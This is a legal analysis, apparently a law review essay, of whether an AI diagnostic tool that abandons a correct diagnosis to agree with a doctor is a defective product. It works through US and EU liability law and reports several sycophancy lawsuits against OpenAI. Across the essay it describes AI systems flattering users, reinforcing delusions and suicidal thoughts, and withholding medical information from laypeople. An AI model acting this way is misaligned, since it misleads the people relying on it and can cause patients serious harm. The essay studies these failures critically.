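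In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery while his doctor was inflating it. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, in which the agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the maker cannot change the design in ways that affect safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held that this process imposed federal requirements specific to the catheter, and that federal law barred the patient's design and warning claims because they would add to those requirements. A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking a state rule that matches a federal one, for example by selling a device that departs from the approved design.

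In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A pacemaker failed because of its lead, the wire that connects it to the heart. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court reasoned that this process compares devices and doesn't impose a particular design, so a design claim under state law didn't conflict with any federal design requirement. At the time, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

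Most AI-enabled devices have come through 510(k) clearance, which requires comparison with an earlier device. A diagnostic tool built on a language model might have no comparable predecessor. Its maker would then probably use De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low-risk and moderate-risk devices. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how preemption applies to devices classified this way.

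The calf-pain tool may never have gone through any of these reviews. If it is non-device CDS, the 1976 clause doesn't apply, because it covers only devices. If it is a device under enforcement discretion, there is no review for a lawsuit to contradict. The maker might argue that Congress and the FDA meant to leave such software unregulated. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which a man sued over a boat motor whose propeller had killed his wife. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided not to, but the Court held that a state court could still hear a claim that the motor should have had one.

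A maker that submits its tool to years of federal scrutiny may be immune from a design claim, while one that avoids review is fully exposed. The reasoning in *Riegel* helps explain the difference. The Court said that the FDA considers everyone who might benefit from a device, whereas a jury sees only the person the device injured. No one in government has weighed the benefits and risks of an exempt tool, so a lawsuit may be the only outside check on its design. Sharkey makes a related point when she recommends product liability as an interim strategy for AI, because lawsuits bring out information about risks that regulators don't yet have.

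Evans and Pasquale think FDA regulation makes a product claim easier to bring. The FDA has authority over devices and other products, not over the practice of medicine, so when it regulates decision-support software, it treats the software as a product. A state court that called the same software a service would in effect be saying the agency had exceeded its powers. They expect state courts to defer to the FDA, especially since judges tend to defer heavily to an agency's scientific decisions. State courts may be less likely to do so now than when they wrote, since the Supreme Court told federal judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

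The two effects pull in opposite directions:

| Status of the tool | FDA review before sale | Does the 1976 clause block a design claim? | Does FDA status suggest a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Full review of safety and effectiveness | Usually | Yes |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an existing device | Usually not | Yes |
| Device under enforcement discretion | None | Almost certainly not | Yes, because it is legally a device |
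| Non-device CDS | None | No | No |

On this reasoning, the maker most exposed to suit is the one whose tool falls under enforcement discretion. The tool is legally a device, which supports calling it a product, and it has had no FDA review that could block the suit. The maker of non-device CDS is nearly as exposed, but it can argue that Congress exempted its tool because software that a clinician can check belongs to medical practice, and so resembles a service. That argument isn't very persuasive, because ladders aren't medical devices either and people often sue over them as products.

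Only the federal government can enforce the device statute, so the patient can't avoid these questions by suing the maker merely for wrongly treating its tool as exempt. She needs a claim that state law recognises.

### Other people's words, free speech and terms of use

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. That protection is harder to apply to a language model's reply, because the tool composes the reply itself, and under the statute a company is responsible for content it even partly creates.

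Because the tool deferred to the doctor, its maker has an unusual argument under Section 230 that the mistaken diagnosis came from someone else and the tool only repeated it. The diagnosis did come from the doctor, but the tool added that a strain was the most likely explanation of the findings, as though something had assessed them, and removed the scan from the recommendations. The patient is suing over those additions and omissions. ArentFox Schiff describes *Garcia* as having rejected a Section 230 defence, but according to the order, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the claim that the app was not a product, so the case is weak authority on Section 230.

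The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and awarding damages for speech restricts it. In *Garcia*, the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which have constitutional protection, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model are expressive. The judge also drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett wondered whether a company that hands its choices to an AI is still expressing anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory". Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised the same defence in a suit over the Florida shooting.

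The First Amendment defence seems weaker for a diagnostic tool than for a companion chatbot. Doctors do much of their work by talking, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects them from malpractice suits over bad advice. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that states may regulate professional conduct in this way even though it involves speech. A maker that sells clinical advice would have trouble explaining why it deserves more protection than the clinician. But if the maker compares its tool to a professional, it strengthens its own argument that the tool is a service rather than a product, so the patient's lawyer has to be careful with the comparison.

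In their terms of use, makers may also state that the tool doesn't give medical advice and that the clinician is responsible for every decision, and cap their own liability at the subscription price. A hospital that accepts such terms is usually bound by them and may also have promised to reimburse the maker for patients' claims. The patient hasn't agreed to these terms and has probably never heard of the tool.

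American courts dealt with this problem a century ago. As Sharkey recounts, the law once let only the buyer of a product sue its seller, so the injured driver of a car had no claim against the manufacturer if a dealer had bought the car first. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) abandoned that rule, and today even a pedestrian can sue. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury from a new product. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room*, written by defence lawyers, cautions that disclaimers alone may not settle liability even when a patient uses a health chatbot directly and has presumably accepted its terms.

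Terms of use can still serve as a warning, for example by telling doctors that the tool may change its assessment to match theirs. An adequate warning can defeat a claim that the maker failed to give one. Its effect depends on whether doctors would see and understand it, not on whether anyone clicked "accept".

### Legislation in Europe and the United States

European Union legislation has settled most of what American courts are still arguing about. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on liability for defective products, lists software as a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that this applies whether the software is stored on a computer or used over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025) calls the directive a major overhaul that will largely make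 it easier to bring claims.

European law still distinguishes products from information, however. According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A maker could argue that the tool's second reply is also information, but it would have to explain why a law that expressly covers AI systems would exclude the answers people buy them for.

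The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs earlier products. But the new directive's recitals treat a substantial modification by the manufacturer, including one made through a software update, as putting a new product on the market. A maker that replaced the language model in an older tool in 2027 might well bring that tool under the new law.

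The patient's country must also have adopted the directive into national law, because until then an EU directive generally gives one private party no rights against another. If the country misses the deadline, she would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Two of the American obstacles largely disappear under the directive. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. European law also has no equivalent of *Riegel*, because the Medical Device Regulation provides that people may claim compensation for damage caused by a defective device, even though an outside body has assessed it. The patient would still have to prove, under the directive's rules, that the tool was defective and caused her injury.

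In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Injured people, state attorneys general, and the US Attorney General could sue. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it, so a hospital that bought the calf-pain tool and left it unchanged would probably not be liable. The tool's maker could be liable if it had reworked another company's model.

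The bill would also forbid developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. Opponents say that uncertainty about liability could deter start-ups and that existing laws such as Section 230 offer some protection. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

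## When agreement is a defect

If the patient gets past those threshold defences, she still has to prove that the tool was defective. American states use different tests for defective design, and the European Union has its own. Her calf-pain claim is strong under some of these tests and weak under others.

### Whose expectations count

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works best when the same person buys the product, uses it and gets hurt. In the calf-pain case, a clinic probably bought the tool, the doctor used it, and the patient was hurt.

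The patient never saw the tool, so she had no expectations about how it would respond to a doctor who disagreed with it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan shows how badly the test can treat such people by citing *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which people injured by a bomb sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser in it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks the court should have considered the victims' expectations. California has let bystanders bring strict-liability claims since 1969, which gives the patient a right to sue but doesn't settle what she was entitled to expect from the tool.

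She has a reasonable case if the court considers the doctor's expectations instead. When jurors have no experience of a specialised product, California allows experts to testify about what its users expect. Doctors who use a tool as a cross-check presumably expect its diagnosis to change only when they learn something new about the patient. The maker could reply that anyone who has used a chatbot knows they tend to agree with their users. If that reply works, it shows a weakness in the test, because a tool could injure many patients and still meet expectations if everyone already knew about its fault.

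California courts also reserve the test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. How a language model should weigh a doctor's opinion against a list of symptoms is probably too technical for that, so a California judge would likely require the risk-utility test in this case.

### A safer answer already inside the product

The risk-utility test weighs the dangers a design change would remove against the drawbacks of making it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many states follow on this point, the patient must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by defence-side lawyers, predicts that sycophancy claims will probably "rise or fall on evidence of feasible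 alternative designs".

California's test is easier for the patient to meet. Under the state's model jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, she must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's costs and disadvantages would have been.

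Plaintiffs in design cases often have to hire an engineer to describe a product that nobody has built. This patient can start from the transcript, which shows that the tool recommended a scan until the doctor gave an unsupported opinion. The tool therefore already contained the medical information it needed, and it gave the safer answer to users who didn't state an opinion. This is the best argument that deference is a defect, because the alternative design is something the tool already does, not a hypothetical product.

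Gringras makes a similar argument in *Defensive AI* about chatbots that patients use. He tested six models and found that they withheld critical medical information from laypeople but readily gave it to people who seemed to be physicians. He argues that the alternative design is therefore "already running in production" and that the company only has to extend it to everyone. His argument is easier to make in one respect, because he attributes the withholding to deliberate safety training, which a company can adjust, whereas presumably nobody set out to build a diagnostic tool that abandons correct answers. But a company can at least say that it withholds frightening diagnoses to prevent panic, while it's hard to see how any patient benefits when a tool drops a correct diagnosis for no reason.

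The neutral-prompt argument shows that the tool can find the clot, but not that anyone can build a version that keeps reporting the clot when a doctor objects and still accepts good corrections. To show that, the patient's expert would have to propose a specific design.

One option is to automatically tell the model that the clinician may be mistaken. In one experiment with GPT-5, this instruction removed the average loss of accuracy. Another is to run the question a second time without the doctor's opinion and base the recommendation on the findings alone. This requires an extra query, and the software must separate opinions from findings. That is easy with "this is surely a strain" but harder with "this doesn't look like a clot", which may reflect something the doctor saw. A third option, recommended in a Stanford Law School post on legal chatbots, is for the system to separate what the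 user asserts from what the record shows and raise the counterarguments before it produces anything consequential. In the calf-pain case, the tool could have replied that the doctor suspects a strain but that the swelling and the flight still warrant a scan.

Under the *Restatement*, the patient doesn't have to produce a working prototype, but she must show that the alternative wouldn't create new dangers as great as those it removes. The neutral-prompt argument therefore gives her most of what she needs to show feasibility, and the parties would then dispute the alternative's side effects.

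The maker may also deny that deference is part of the tool's "design". Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, is a design choice, so an instruction to please users could be a design defect. But he points out that training finds a model's internal settings by automated trial and error, so developers discover many of its tendencies rather than designing them. This distinction seems to help the maker of a decision-support tool less than the developer of the underlying model. The maker chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what doctors would see on the screen, and each of these choices affects how often the tool defers to them.

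### The maker's answers

Makers have to design for foreseeable use, and doctors will foreseeably bring wrong diagnoses to a diagnostic tool. The maker might argue that the tool gave the doctor what the doctor wanted, but the doctor only stated an opinion and didn't ask the tool to agree with it. The patient asked for nothing. Ramakrishnan expects AI companies to favour their users' wishes over other people's safety for commercial reasons, much as car companies have often put passengers ahead of pedestrians. A tool that defers to the doctor fits that pattern, because it pleases the doctor while the patient bears the risk.

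The maker has a stronger defense if the doctor tells the tool to write a discharge note for a strain, though the tool could still write the note and add that nobody has ruled out a clot.

The doctor's expertise is a better defence, because a trained professional had better information than the tool and could have checked its answer. But as *Lowe v. Cerner* shows, courts don't treat a skilled user as a substitute for a safe design. Expertise does affect the likelihood of harm. If doctors usually caught bad answers, a redesign would prevent fewer injuries. The tool's deference weakens that check, however, because it gives this bad answer only to doctors who already believe it.

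The maker can also argue that the tool's replies vary randomly, so the same conversation might have ended well on another day and one bad reply proves little about the design. But a design claim is about the whole product line, and the patient can prove it with rates of bad replies. As Gringras points out, conversations with an AI leave an exact transcript, and an expert can put the same case to the same model under different conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert reruns the calf-pain conversation 200 times with the doctor's remark and 200 times with a neutral follow-up. If the tool drops the scan 90 times in the first set and 6 times in the second, chance is not a plausible explanation. The patient's lawyer would have to make sure the maker preserved the version the doctor used.

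National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that developers have also suggested design-defect law can't apply to language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. Ramakrishnan has a good answer. Courts already judge whether a company trained and supervised its staff properly from evidence such as accident rates, without anyone explaining what happened in an employee's brain.

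The harder problem with deference rates is that no legal rule defines how high is too high. Published rates for GPT-4o alone vary so much between tests that each side's expert could choose one that favors that side. A court should give the most weight to tests of the finished product that imitate how doctors use it.

Many states let a plaintiff avoid this kind of proof when a product obviously malfunctions, as when the steering fails on a new car. The calf-pain patient probably can't use that shortcut, because a strain is a plausible explanation for a sore calf after a run, and a competent colleague might have agreed with the doctor. The tool's second answer looks like a malfunction only when compared with its first.

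Finally, the maker could argue that all language models defer to some extent and that its tool was as good as the technology allowed. In most states that argument is relevant but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Models available at the same time differ a lot in how often they defer, so a maker can't treat a high rate of deference as unavoidable.

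The date of sale matters. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced the version of ChatGPT at issue in one lawsuit, and OpenAI designed some of the changes to reduce sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that. A maker that sold a tool in early 2024 could say with some justification that nobody knew how to fix the problem, but that would be much harder to argue for a tool sold today.

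### Counting the needless challenges

Fortune also reported complaints from some users that GPT-5 went too far, which supports the other side. A tool that defers less will disagree more, sometimes wrongly. Doctors may tire of its warnings and stop reading them, as many already do with drug alerts. This is the most serious objection to calling deference a defect, because the risk-utility test requires weighing these drawbacks against the benefits of less deference.

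Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor tells the tool a diagnosis in each of 100,000 consultations. In 10,000, the doctor is wrong and the tool would be right if given only the findings. In another 15,000, the doctor is right and the tool would be wrong if given only the findings. The redesign makes no difference in the remaining 75,000.

| What the tool does | Current design | Redesign | Change |
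|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the doctor's wrong diagnosis (of 10,000) | 3,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 fewer |
| Needlessly challenges the doctor's right diagnosis (of 15,000) | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3,000 more |

Ignoring the cost of building and running the new version, the redesign is worthwhile if 2,500 endorsed errors cost more than 3,000 needless challenges. The average endorsed error would therefore have to cost more than 1.2 times as much as the average needless challenge (3,000 / 2,500).

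Most errors don't kill anyone, so whether the redesign meets that standard depends on how often an endorsed error causes serious harm. Suppose a needless challenge takes up $10 of the doctor's time and one in five leads to an unnecessary $200 scan. Each needless challenge then costs $50 on average, and the redesign pays only if an endorsed error costs more than $60 on average. If the only errors that matter are those that cause a $1 million injury, the redesign pays as long as more than one endorsed error in about 17,000 causes one. The true rate is surely far higher for swollen legs and chest pain, but it may not be for mild rashes.

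A needless challenge does little harm if the doctor reads one sentence and moves on, but the harm is serious if it leads to an invasive test or persuades the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, in which case the redesign has caused the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

The break-even figure also depends on how often the doctors and the tool are wrong. If the doctors were wrong half as often, the redesign would prevent only 1,250 endorsements, and an endorsed error would have to do 2.4 times as much harm as a needless challenge for the redesign to break even. If the tool were more accurate and wrongly disagreed in 7,500 cases instead of 15,000, the redesign would add only 1,500 needless challenges and the figure would fall to 0.6. A maker with an inaccurate tool therefore has a better excuse for letting it defer to doctors, but using that excuse would conflict with advertising the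 tool as accurate.

A challenge helps only if the doctor acts on it. The current tool correctly maintains its disagreement with the doctor in 6,500 cases. If doctors act on half of those challenges, they correct 3,250 errors. The redesigned tool does so in 9,000 cases, and doctors would correct 4,500 errors at the same rate. But only 67% of its challenges are justified, compared with 81% for the current tool, so doctors may start to pay less attention. If they act on 40% of the redesigned tool's justified challenges, they correct 3,600 errors, which removes most of the gain. Below about 36%, they correct fewer errors than they did with the current tool.

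A maker that relies on this argument should have to show that doctors respond that way, a burden it would bear in California anyway. It should also have to explain why it couldn't design the tool to challenge doctors strongly on dangerous diagnoses and less on minor ones. That design would keep most of the benefit and avoid many of the needless challenges, so the patient's lawyer should probably propose it as the alternative. For a possible clot in the leg, where the check is a painless ultrasound, I expect the balance to favour the patient.

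### The rule for prescription devices

Section 6 of the *Restatement (Third)* sets a much stricter test for finding a prescription drug or device defective in design. The design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew the risks and benefits wouldn't prescribe the product for any class of patients. A drug that is dangerous for most people but the best treatment for a few isn't defective under this test, because doctors can choose who gets it.

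The calf-pain patient would almost certainly lose under this rule, even if a safer alternative design existed. The maker would need only one group of patients for whom a reasonable doctor would use the tool, and even a tool that defers is useful to a doctor who has no opinion yet.

The rule probably doesn't apply. It covers products that can legally reach patients only through a prescription, and nobody prescribes decision support. A maker could argue that software sold only to clinicians is close enough, but that argument would be harder to make if the maker had told the FDA that its tool is not a device. The reasons for the rule don't fit well either. A chemist often can't remove a drug's side effect without making a different drug, whereas a software company can change its tool's instructions for every customer overnight. Few courts have adopted the rule even for drugs, and Nebraska's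 Supreme Court rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000). Some states protect prescription products in other ways, so the patient's lawyer would still have to check the law in the patient's state.

### Warning the doctor

The patient could also claim that the maker failed to warn about the tool's deference to its user. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription product meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who then decides what to tell the patient. Even if the doctrine doesn't strictly cover decision support, only a warning to the clinician makes sense here, since the patient never used the tool.

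Gringras notes that New Jersey's Supreme Court made an exception in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999) for drugs that companies advertise directly to consumers. That could matter for a health chatbot, but not for a tool that a company markets only to clinicians.

The doctrine treats the doctor as a safeguard between the product and the patient. A warning that the tool defers to its user has to make doctors doubt answers that agree with them, and a line in the terms of use is unlikely to do that. Arnold & Porter advises AI companies that failure-to-warn claims often depend on when, where and how often a warning appears. A useful warning would appear beside the second reply and disclose that the doctor's opinion had changed the ranking.

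The maker would probably argue that doctors are sophisticated users and that the risk was obvious. Doctors know that software makes mistakes, but they can't tell when a particular reply merely copies their own opinion, so this risk isn't obvious to them when they use the tool.

A good warning wouldn't necessarily defeat the design claim. Under the *Restatement*, if a warning would still leave a significant risk, a maker that can reasonably remove the danger should do so. The warning claim is therefore most useful to the patient as a fallback if the court finds that no safer design was feasible.

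### Article 7 of the European directive

Under Article 7 of the EU's new product liability directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The expectation test is based on what the public at large is entitled to expect, which avoids the American problem of deciding whether the doctor's or the patient's expectations count. Ramakrishnan mentions the similar wording of the 1985 directive as a possible model for a less consumer-centred test.

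The patient doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although evidence of one would help her. The court considers all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 suit her case. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use by doctors who are wrong. Another is the product's presentation, so a maker that advertises a "second opinion" raises the level of safety people may expect. A third, for products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, is any failure to prevent it. She could argue that a diagnostic cross-check belongs in that group. The maker would say that its tool exists to inform doctors, and that preventing harm is the doctors' job.

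There is also an answer to the objection about randomness in European law. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the individual one was faulty. The court stressed the patients' vulnerability and how much safety they were entitled to expect. Decision support is less critical than a pacemaker, but the reasoning supports using failure rates to prove a defect.

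The directive also allows a court to presume that a product was defective, for example if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

Two provisions favour the maker. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so a newer model that defers less doesn't by itself prove a defect. And in most member states the maker isn't liable if the defect could not have been discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time. This defence doesn't cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed. Researchers have published tests for sycophancy for years, so a maker today could hardly claim that deference was undiscoverable.

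### Lawsuits that allege sycophancy

Plaintiffs have alleged in court that sycophancy is a design defect. The suits below concern ordinary ChatGPT users and people those users harmed, not clinicians.

The main group is the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the judge who coordinated the twelve cases also stayed them until a trial judge is assigned. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the suits. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "sycophantic design" by building it to please and validate its users, and that it reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts as a result. The judge's order was procedural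 and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

The best-known of these suits concerns the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They rely on the consumer-expectations test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. That test suits their case better than the calf-pain patient's, because their son used the product himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

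Another of the coordinated suits resembles the calf-pain case more closely, because the person who died wasn't the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her son's delusion that people were conspiring against him, and that he killed her because of it. The estate also alleges, in a complaint quoted by Fortune, that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT "not to challenge false premises". If the estate can prove that, it can point to a specific design choice, which the calf-pain patient can't. A federal judge has let a parallel suit continue alongside the state cases, as Courthouse News reports, but that ruling wasn't about defect either.

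Scott Winters, the pastor who had a clot in his lungs, makes the allegations medically closest to the calf-pain case. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and that only eight to ten more episodes would justify seeing a professional. If so, the advice was terrible, but it wasn't necessarily deference. To find out, an expert would have to give the same model Winters's symptoms without his hopes or beliefs and see whether it recommended a doctor.

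*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the case about ChatGPT's legal advice, often comes up in this discussion. The insurer is suing for interference with a settlement, aiding abuse of the legal process, and unlicensed practice of law, but it didn't plead a design defect. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that the insurer invoked product liability only in a brief opposing OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The case was still pending in October. Stanford Law School, not a court, described ChatGPT's sycophancy as a defect.

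In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards, including safety tests. The letter was a warning and does not have the force of a ruling. In October 2026 eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas also sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas is relying on consumer-protection law, under which a state can win by proving that a company misled the public, so a victory might not establish that the design was defective.

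### The case for negligence instead

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence suits AI better than product liability does, though he is open to both. Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and it doesn't depend on whether software is a product.

Negligence also covers more situations, because product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product commercially. Suppose a hospital builds a decision-support tool on an open model and only its own doctors use it. If the tool defers to a doctor and a patient is hurt, there may be no sale on which to base a product claim, but the patient can still argue that the hospital was careless.

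Ramakrishnan mainly worries that jurors assessing a "design" will focus on the finished product and neglect how the company tested, monitored and released it. When a tool defers to its user, the most natural complaint may be that the maker never checked for this. In a negligence claim, a jury can consider that complaint directly by deciding whether a reasonably careful company would have tested how a diagnostic tool responds to mistaken doctors before selling it. In a design claim, the same evidence comes in only indirectly.

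He also argues that strict liability can discourage testing, because a company that tests for deference creates evidence that a future plaintiff can use. Negligence has the same drawback, but partly offsets it because failing to test can itself be careless. This is an advantage when the fault is deference, which nobody can see in a single conversation.

However, deference seems to fit product law better than many of Ramakrishnan's examples, such as stolen models, internal experiments and poor monitoring, where no alternative design would have helped. The calf-pain patient can identify an alternative design, and the comparison with a neutral prompt lets jurors see what that design would have done. In California, relying on negligence alone would also put her at a disadvantage, because only the risk-utility test requires the maker to justify its design.

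To help people who can't afford experts, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is clearly flawed. His examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions. Agreeing that a sore calf is a strain is much less extreme, so the patient would probably still need an expert to show how often the tool defers to its users.

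She can usually plead both claims, but they may not be independent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury couldn't find a car's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. If the jury decides that the benefit of fewer needless challenges justified the tool's deference, a claim that the maker designed it carelessly will probably fail too. A claim that the maker carelessly failed to test it or to warn doctors might survive, because it concerns the company's conduct rather than the tool's design.

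## Whether the agreement caused the harm

Whether the patient pleads defective design or negligence, she must also prove that the tool's fault caused her injury. This is probably the hardest part of her case, because the doctor had already reached the wrong conclusion when the tool agreed with it. The maker could admit that the tool should not have agreed, but argue that she would have gone home without a scan anyway.

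Courts usually apply a but-for test, under which the patient has to show a probability above 50% that the injury would not have happened without the fault. California's "substantial factor" test is less lenient than it sounds, because under the state's model jury instruction, conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

### Without the tool, or without the fault

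In a design claim, a court compares what happened to the patient with what would have happened if the tool had kept its answer instead of agreeing with the doctor. It does not compare it with a visit in which the doctor had no tool, because the maker was entitled to sell a diagnostic tool and only the difference made by the defect counts. The safer design that the patient describes to prove the defect also serves as the comparison for causation.

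Car-crash cases follow the same logic. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a car's steering shaft towards the driver's head. The design had not caused the collision, but a federal appeals court let the driver sue over the injuries that a safer design would have prevented. The court compared his car with a safer car, not with having no car. In the calf-pain case, the doctor's mistaken diagnosis corresponds to the collision.

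The comparison with no tool matters for other claims. The patient may argue that a careful company would have tested the tool, seen the results and kept it off the market, or that the clinic should never have bought it. Under either argument, the doctor would have had no tool that day.

### A thousand mistaken diagnoses

As an invented example, suppose doctors initially misdiagnose 1,000 patients, and each is injured unless someone corrects the diagnosis in time.

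| What the doctors use | Errors corrected in time | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 300 | 700 |
| An independent tool | 550 | 450 |
| A deferring tool | 250 | 750 |

Even without a tool, doctors correct 300 errors because a test result comes back or a colleague objects. Doctors who use the deferring tool correct slightly fewer, if we assume that false reassurance stops some of them from looking again.

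Of the 750 patients injured after their doctors used the deferring tool, an independent tool would have saved 300 (550 − 250), or 40%, and having no tool would have saved 50 (300 − 250), or about 7%. These figures assume that every error caught with the deferring tool would also have been caught in the other two settings. Neither figure reaches "more likely than not", so a patient with only these statistics loses on either comparison, even though the defect injured 300 of the 750.

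Given these figures for the deferring tool, an independent tool would have to correct more than 625 of the 1,000 errors before the average injured patient could win. The estimate that it would have saved 300 of the 750 also assumes that it catches every error the deferring tool catches. If it missed some of those, it would have saved more than 300. But an error easy enough to catch with a deferring tool is probably easy to catch with a better one, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher.

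But a court decides one patient's case, and evidence about her doctor can raise or lower the 40%. A doctor who had already printed the discharge papers would probably have ignored any reply. One who went back to the tool after rejecting its answer may still have been open to persuasion.

### Paying for a lost chance

Some states relax the all-or-nothing rule by treating the lost chance of a better outcome as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. Other states have rejected the doctrine, as Texas did in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). French courts compensate lost chances in medical cases, while German courts generally do not.

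In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts explained how to calculate the damages. The jury subtracts the patient's chance after the malpractice from her chance before it, then multiplies the full damages by the difference. In the illustration, a patient's chance of a timely correction falls 30 points, from 55% to 25%, so the damages for a $1 million injury would be $300,000.

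That formula undercharges the maker. If all 750 injured patients collected $300,000, the maker would pay $225 million for a defect that did $300 million of harm. The formula falls short because the 30 points are an average over all 1,000 patients, including the 250 who escaped injury and won't sue. Multiplying instead by the 40% chance that an independent tool would have saved an injured patient gives $400,000 each, or $300 million in total. Under the ordinary rule, the maker would pay nothing. If the independent tool corrected 650 errors instead of 550, that chance would exceed 50% and the maker would owe all 750 patients in full, although the defect had injured only 400 of them.

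Loss of chance may not help against the maker, though. Courts developed the doctrine for malpractice, and *Matsuyama* expressly limited its ruling to malpractice cases. A patient in Massachusetts could recover for a lost chance from the doctor but would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine to the maker. She would have a fair argument, since *Matsuyama* relied partly on the good statistics available in medicine, and repeated tests of a tool can produce them too.

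### How agreement affects confidence

A tool that agrees with a doctor's mistake can harm the patient by not raising an objection that would have changed the doctor's mind, or by making the doctor more confident in the mistake. Only the added confidence makes the patient worse off than if the doctor had used no tool.

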